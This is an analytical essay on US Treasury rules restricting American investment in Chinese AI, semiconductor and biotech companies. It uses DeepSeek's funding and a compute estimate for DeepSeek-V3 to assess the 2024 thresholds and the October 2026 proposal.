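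Investors rushed to take part. One paid a go-between 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) for an introduction to Liang and traveled to Hangzhou three times, but never met him and got the money back. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the first round closed in June at around 50 billion yuan, about 20 billion of it from Liang himself. The second raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* calls it the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the biggest outside contributors to both rounds. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026) puts state investors' share at about 2 percent of the first round and 27 percent of the second.

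DeepSeek's first outside funding round gave it money and a market price for its shares, but Liang showed little interest in his investors' advice. Most had to invest through a partnership he managed, and they received financial information but no votes. Only a state AI fund invested directly and got voting rights, as 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*.

DeepSeek reached the front rank in AI without American investors. This strongly supports the official's remark that China doesn't need American money. It also counts against the strong claim that Chinese AI companies need American investors' know-how to keep up.

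DeepSeek's success does not rule out the weaker claim that American investors speed up the companies they back. DeepSeek is one company, and people study it because it succeeded. Unlike most start-ups, it had a founder rich enough to pay for years of research himself. A Chinese chip designer without such a founder might still gain a lot from an American fund. DeepSeek might also have grown faster with one, for example if an experienced investor had pressed Liang to price the stock options before his researchers began to leave.

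DeepSeek then faced a chip shortage that money could not solve. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia, but Huawei could initially supply only about 16,000 and had raised the price.

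## Which investments were restricted, and how the scope grew

The emergency powers law behind the program lets a president regulate transactions in property but exempts most exchanges of information, so the Treasury could not simply forbid Americans to share know-how with Chinese companies. One commenter argued that the draft rule broke this limit because in practice it regulated access to expertise and professional networks. The Treasury replied in the final rule that giving a company such access is not a covered transaction. A partner at a California fund may therefore introduce a Shanghai founder to chip engineers, as long as the partner doesn't invest.

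The Treasury restricted the deals that usually come with know-how. It said it was focusing on investments with "a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits", and it defined the rule's scope by type of deal and type of technology.

### Deals covered and deals exempt

The 2024 rule covers Americans' venture capital and private equity stakes, joint ventures and new facilities in China. It also covers deals by foreign companies that Americans control. A US parent with more than half the votes in a foreign subsidiary must report the subsidiary's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to stop prohibited ones.

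The main exemptions are:

- *Listed shares and index funds.* The buyer normally supplies only cash.
- *Some limited-partner stakes.* An American institution may put money into a foreign fund if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for restricted deals.
- *Buyouts of Chinese owners.* These take the company out of Chinese hands.
- *Routine corporate finance.* This includes some transfers within a company and some loans that a group of banks makes together.
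- *Older commitments.* Investors may complete deals that they were bound to make before Biden's order.

The rule's treatment of limited partners fits the know-how argument less well than its exemption for listed shares. A pension fund that commits $50 million to a Singapore fund still needs the contractual promise, even though it may never speak to a Chinese founder. A famous institution's name might help the fund attract other investors, but for limited partners the rule restricts money at least as much as advice.

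Intangible benefits also explain why the Treasury refused to exempt companies that do only a little restricted work. Commenters asked for a minimum level of restricted activity, because an investment might have nothing to do with a company's small chip project. The Treasury answered that an investor's help benefits the whole company and cannot be confined to the harmless parts. This is convincing for a start-up with thirty employees, but less so for a large manufacturer whose chip project is in a separate division with its own managers.

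### Formal rights and informal help

Listed shares and limited-partner stakes lose their exemption if the investor gets a seat on the board or any other right beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder. Bauerle Danzman objected that a test of formal rights misses informal help. For example, an experienced technology investor could buy a small stake in a listed Chinese company and advise its founder by telephone every week. The purchase would look passive because no contract would mention the calls.

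She proposed an "intangible benefits test" based on the help an investor was likely to give as well as the rights it acquired. It would match the officials' argument much better than the rule does. But it would be hard to apply, because the investor would have to predict its own behavior and the Treasury would have to prove what was said in private conversations.

The Treasury kept the test of formal rights in the final rule, and its answer to a related request suggests why. Some commenters wanted it to borrow definitions from the CFIUS rules on inbound investment. The Treasury replied that CFIUS examines the facts of each case, whereas outbound investors have to decide for themselves whether the rule applies, so they need clear thresholds. That is a good practical reason, and a test of informal help might also have strengthened the objection that the program was really regulating information.

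### AI in three versions of the rules

The Treasury changed its approach to AI more than its approach to deals. In its August 2023 draft, it considered only an AI system's intended use. It planned to ban investment in companies developing AI exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Investors in companies developing AI exclusively for certain other uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots, would only have to report their investments.

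This left out general-purpose models, such as one that writes code and answers questions, because they have no exclusive use even if an army is one of their users. In its 2024 rule, the Treasury therefore added thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The rule prohibits investments in companies developing a model above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Investors must report investments in companies developing other models above 10^23 operations. The Treasury kept the restrictions on particular uses but worded them somewhat more broadly.

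DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much difference this makes. DeepSeek's technical report gives the two figures needed for an estimate. The model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. So the total is roughly:

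6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This leaves out some smaller costs, but not nearly enough to triple the total. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore about 33 times above the reporting threshold and at about a third of the threshold for a ban. The three versions would treat a Chinese company training such a model for general use as follows:

| Version | AI investments banned | AI investments to report | Company training a model like DeepSeek-V3 |
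|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 draft | AI exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | AI exclusively for certain other uses | No restriction |
| 2024 rule, now in force | AI for those military and security uses; models above 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for mainly biological data | Other models above 10^23 operations; AI for certain other uses | Report |
| October 2026 proposal | Any AI system | None | Ban |

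The Treasury also tried to stop companies from avoiding the 2024 thresholds through distillation, which uses the answers of a larger model to train a small one with little compute. Under the rule, the compute for both models counts. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-V3 would therefore require a report even if its own training used almost no compute. However, an investor may find this hard to check if the larger model belongs to another company that keeps its training compute secret.

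### Why compute thresholds age

Compute is a useful measure because companies can calculate it before anyone has tested what a model can do. But it doesn't measure ability, and better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds each year, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations in the first year could be matched with 10^25 a year later and about 3.3 × 10^24 the year after that, the same as DeepSeek-V3. The first model would be well above the threshold for a ban, so an American fund could not back it, but the fund could back the third by filing a report. DeepSeek's report described V3 as comparable to leading closed models when it came out, so a company did not have to cross the threshold to compete with the best. American chip controls probably made this problem worse by giving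 Chinese companies a strong reason to use less compute.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. As chips improve and companies spend more, even ordinary models pass 10^23 operations. The reporting requirement then covers a growing number of these models, while the ban misses some of the most capable ones.

In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop the thresholds. The ban would then apply to Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system", or "SI system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). President Trump had renamed AI "super intelligence" in an executive order three weeks earlier, so the term does not mean that the system is smarter than people (Stan, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, 2026).

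According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, the Treasury dropped the thresholds because the technology was advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. That is a good reason to abandon a fixed number, but it doesn't alone justify banning everything. The Treasury could have updated the number every year, or required reports for all AI investments and banned those in companies with military customers.

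The flat ban also abandons the Treasury's 2024 aim of not broadly covering companies whose AI was only for consumers or other harmless civilian uses. The Treasury's definition of an AI system was already very wide then, since it included any software or hardware that ran even partly on AI, but limits on use and compute narrowed the rule. The ban has no such limits, so the definition determines its scope. Rhodium Group expects the ban to cover agent software, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

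### How narrow the program was in practice

The U.S. Treasury's proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, all for investments in semiconductors and AI. That is about 57 a year. By coincidence, Chinese AI companies also averaged about 57 deals a year with American participants between 2015 and 2021, according to the CSET researchers' count.

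The comparison is rough because the notifications cover chips as well as AI and leave out deals that the rule bans. Still, the number of notifications is tiny for an economy the size of the United States, which supports the officials' promise that most investors would never notice the program. It is much weaker evidence that the rule was well targeted, because American investment in China had been falling since 2021 and some investors may have failed to report their deals.

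*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) describes the first fine under the program. A Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, and Amidi did not report it. The Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026).

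The fine was more than twice the investment, which makes more sense if the danger is know-how rather than money. Amidi is also the parent of Plug and Play, a Silicon Valley business that introduces start-ups to investors and large companies, so its contacts could easily be more useful to Noematrix than the cash. However, the Treasury's account doesn't show that Noematrix received any such help.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the program was too narrow, while Patrick McHenry, the Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, praised its focus. They saw the threat differently. A narrow program makes sense if a few technologies matter far more than the rest, because extra restrictions would mostly impose costs on Americans. But if any American investment can strengthen a hostile government, a program that produces five reports a month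 doesn't address most of the problem. One commenter on the draft rule took this second view and wanted threatening companies cut off from all American investors and capital markets.

### From know-how to American capital

Trump moved toward that position in February 2025, a month after the program took effect. His *America First Investment Policy* memorandum kept Biden's phrase "intangible benefits" but complained mainly that China was exploiting American capital to modernize its military. He objected to Chinese companies selling shares to Americans on public exchanges and lobbying to be included in American index funds. He also said his administration would consider restricting investments in listed shares, including investments by pension funds and university endowments.

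This changes the argument, because Biden's officials had exempted listed shares on the ground that China didn't need the money. If money itself is the danger, that exemption is a loophole. Trump's memorandum doesn't address the objection that other buyers could replace Americans in the stock market. A government might still want its citizens to stop profiting from Chinese weapons companies, but that is a moral reason, and acting on it would do little to slow weapons development.

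Congress adopted some of the same language in the COINS Act, which became law on 18 December 2025. It said the president should prevent countries of concern from exploiting American capital. The act put the program into statute for seven years, added high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies, and let the Treasury add more. It also extended the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, although the Treasury has said Venezuela does not currently meet the definition. The new countries probably matter less than the new technologies, since sanctions already block much American investment in those countries.

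The argument about capital has also spread outside government. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who says capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". DeepSeek's very large funding rounds in 2026 suggest that this is not true of the leading Chinese AI companies, though it may be true of a start-up with no other backers.

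### The yard expands

Rhodium Group concluded that the Treasury was "expanding the yard and raising the fence" with the October proposal. The flat ban on AI investments does both, since it covers companies the current rule doesn't cover and prohibits deals that investors can now make if they report them.

Biotechnology is the largest proposed addition to the yard. The ban would cover Chinese companies that use biological systems to make drugs, vaccines or biofuels, and those that make brain-computer interfaces or certain biomanufacturing equipment. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, lists the Treasury's reasons, which include the spread of biological weapons and China's development of its own technology for military and surveillance use. The Treasury also cites harm to American supply chains, a concern that Biden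 had left out of his order.

The danger of biological weapons is a strong reason to restrict work on toxins but a weak reason to restrict biofuels. Securing supply chains is a more natural reason for such a broad list, though Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease had already argued that investment controls are poorly suited to that. American drugmakers may also lose access to Chinese discoveries that European rivals can still buy, and Rhodium Group says this worries the Treasury.

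Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to begin by requiring reports on biotechnology, to learn where the risks lay before banning much. Officials had hesitated to restrict the field because they did not know how to define its sensitive parts. The proposal mostly avoids that problem by setting no technical limits. This makes the ban easy to write, but also so broad that it is much harder to describe as a "small yard".

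Other changes are easier to defend on military grounds. Any reportable deal would become prohibited if the company appeared on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Checking the list is a more direct test of military risk than banning investment in all AI developers, because it depends on what the government knows about a particular company. The Treasury would also cover companies outside China if a Chinese person could direct their management or if their main business activities were in China. Rhodium Group thinks this is meant to prevent another case like Manus, which moved its parent company to Singapore.

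Yet the Treasury would keep the exemption for many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang. This is the clearest sign that the know-how argument still shapes the program, because the exemption would make little sense if American capital were the main danger. An American could not put $10,000 into a private Chinese company that makes an AI travel planner, but could buy $10 million of shares in a listed Chinese AI company, as long as no other restriction applied.

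Reports differ on whether small investments are exempt. Wiseman and Tang write that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says this exemption covers only the duty to report, and Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) also finds no exemption for small direct investments in the banned category. The narrower exemption fits the Treasury's reasoning better, since a small investment can come with valuable help.

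The proposal is open for comment until 7 December 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The new restrictions would not apply retroactively. Until they take effect, an American fund may invest in a Chinese company with a general-purpose model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but it must notify the Treasury no later than 30 days after the deal closes.
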